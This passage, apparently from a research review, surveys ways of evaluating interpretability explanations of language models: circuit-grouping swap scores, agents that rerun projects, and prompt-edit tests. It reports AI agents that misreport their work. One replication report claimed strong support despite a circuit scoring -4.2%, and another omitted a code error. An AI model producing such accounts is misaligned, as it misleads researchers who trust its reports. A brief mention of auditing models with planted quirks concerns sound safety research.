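| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.21 | **0.03** | -0.08 | 0.12 | **0.21** |
| Indirect object, Pythia | 0.10 | **0.07** | 0.00 | **0.15** | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | -0.02 | **0.00** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.02** | 0.05 | **0.06** |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | -0.13 | **-0.09** | -0.09 | **-0.08** |

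On the GPT-2 indirect object circuit, the agent has a higher average score than the baseline but a lower best score. On entity tracking, the baseline is higher on both. Across all five circuits, the agent has the higher average on two and the higher best score on one.

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Each system's 15 groupings per circuit come from only three separate analyses, each grouped five times. On the GPT-2 circuit, the scores varied by about 0.09 for the agent and 0.13 for the baseline. If those figures are standard deviations and the three analyses are the only independent runs, the standard error of the 0.11 gap is about 0.09, so the agent's lead could easily be due to chance. The entity-tracking gap of 0.04 is smaller but more reliable, because scores on that circuit varied by only about 0.02.

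The average is the right number for somebody who plans to run the agent once. The best run matters to somebody who can run it 15 times and keep the tightest grouping, since this score can be computed without a reference answer. But this only helps if tight groupings are also good ones.

Haklay and colleagues checked this by computing Kendall's rank correlation between the swap score and agreement with the published grouping. The correlation is 1 if the two scores put the runs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

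| Task | Rank correlation with the published grouping |
|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.739 |
| Acronyms | 0.506 |
| Entity tracking | 0.378 |
| Coloured objects | 0.318 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | 0.034 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.739 means the two scores agree on which of two runs is better about 87% of the time. With a correlation of 0.034, they agree 52% of the time, so on the Pythia circuit, choosing the run with the tightest grouping would be hardly better than choosing one at random.

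The published grouping may partly explain that. Four of its seven roles have only one head, and one of those is the doubtful previous-token head. A head alone in its group gets a silhouette score of zero by the usual convention. Nobody can tell whether a new circuit will behave like the GPT-2 one or the Pythia one without a reliable human grouping to compare with, but the swap score was supposed to make such a grouping unnecessary.

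The swap test has other weaknesses. Swapping two heads that have little effect on the task changes little, so they look alike even if they do different things. Two heads that do the same thing in distant layers may look different because each has learned to use the kind of information available at its own layer. The score also doesn't depend on the written explanations, so an agent that grouped the three name movers together but described them as punctuation detectors would lose no points.

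### Rerunning the research behind an explanation

An agent can also reach a correct explanation without evidence for it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their planted circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It described about 77% of the tasks correctly, the same as their structured agent. But it changed the network's activity to test a hypothesis in only 15 cases. In another 12 it only observed the network, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

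In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reviews interpretability research by rerunning it. It receives a project's plan, code, data and report, and uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and reproduces the numbers, and whether the findings hold for new data or a new model. They tested it on 30 projects: ten in which an agent replicated published work, ten open-ended investigations by an agent, and ten code repositories written by people.

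In a replication of the indirect object circuit, the agent's report concluded that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. But when the agent had run its proposed circuit alone, the circuit achieved -4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so it slightly preferred the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. A judge comparing the agent's conclusion with the original paper could have given it full marks.

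In a replication of the acronyms circuit, the report gave a correlation of 0.66. The reviewing agent got 0.72 and found that the original code had used only the first 20 examples. The report didn't mention this error, which made the result look worse than it was.

Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 projects. The reviewing agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. When Bai and colleagues didn't let the agent run code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

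Some of the 51 extra problems may be false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran the review three times and counted a checklist item as failed if any run failed it. If each run wrongly failed 5% of sound items, independently of the others, the combined review would wrongly fail 14% of them. Only one expert reviewed each project, and the experts were all authors on the paper. They rated the agent's reviews above 4.7 out of 5 on average, though, so most of its complaints were probably reasonable.

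This kind of review scores the research rather than the explanation, so a careful project could pass even if its conclusion later turns out to be wrong. The indirect object report should fail, even though its conclusion matches the literature.

### Editing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues test explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It said randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. An investigating agent suspected that the parameter names had misled Gemma. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in one of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else.

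Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviours like this in responses to prompts mostly from real conversations, and runs about 10 to 15 such experiments on each. A judge then rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the written explanation, and only investigations that average at least 8 go into the evaluation set. Many of these explanations are probably still incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as their answer key.

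Each question in the resulting test describes an edit and asks whether it would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. The test omits edits with changes in between. With 30 responses before each edit and 30 after, chance would almost never produce a change of 50 points. The "no" answers are slightly less reliable, since an edit with a true effect of 30 points would show a change of 15 points or less about 11% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating each edit and dropping the roughly 10% of questions whose results don't replicate.

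They used the test to compare three tools that read a model's internal activity: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe the activity in words. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the effect of each edit from the conversation alone or with one of the tools. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, AUROC (how well the predictions separate "yes" from "no" cases) changed by between -0.012 and +0.004 in every setting they tried, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

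In AuditBench, by contrast, activation oracles clearly helped the agent with at least one planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think that training a model to have a quirk leaves an unusual concept in its activations, which a tool can detect even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor already has. A useful explanation would therefore have to show whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence only.

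The test covers only behaviours that somebody can switch on or off by editing the prompt, and anyone able to do that can run the edit instead of predicting its effect. It also does not identify the mechanism. Renaming the parameters shows that their names caused Gemma's mistake, but not which heads were involved.

An explanation's usefulness can also depend on its reader. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.
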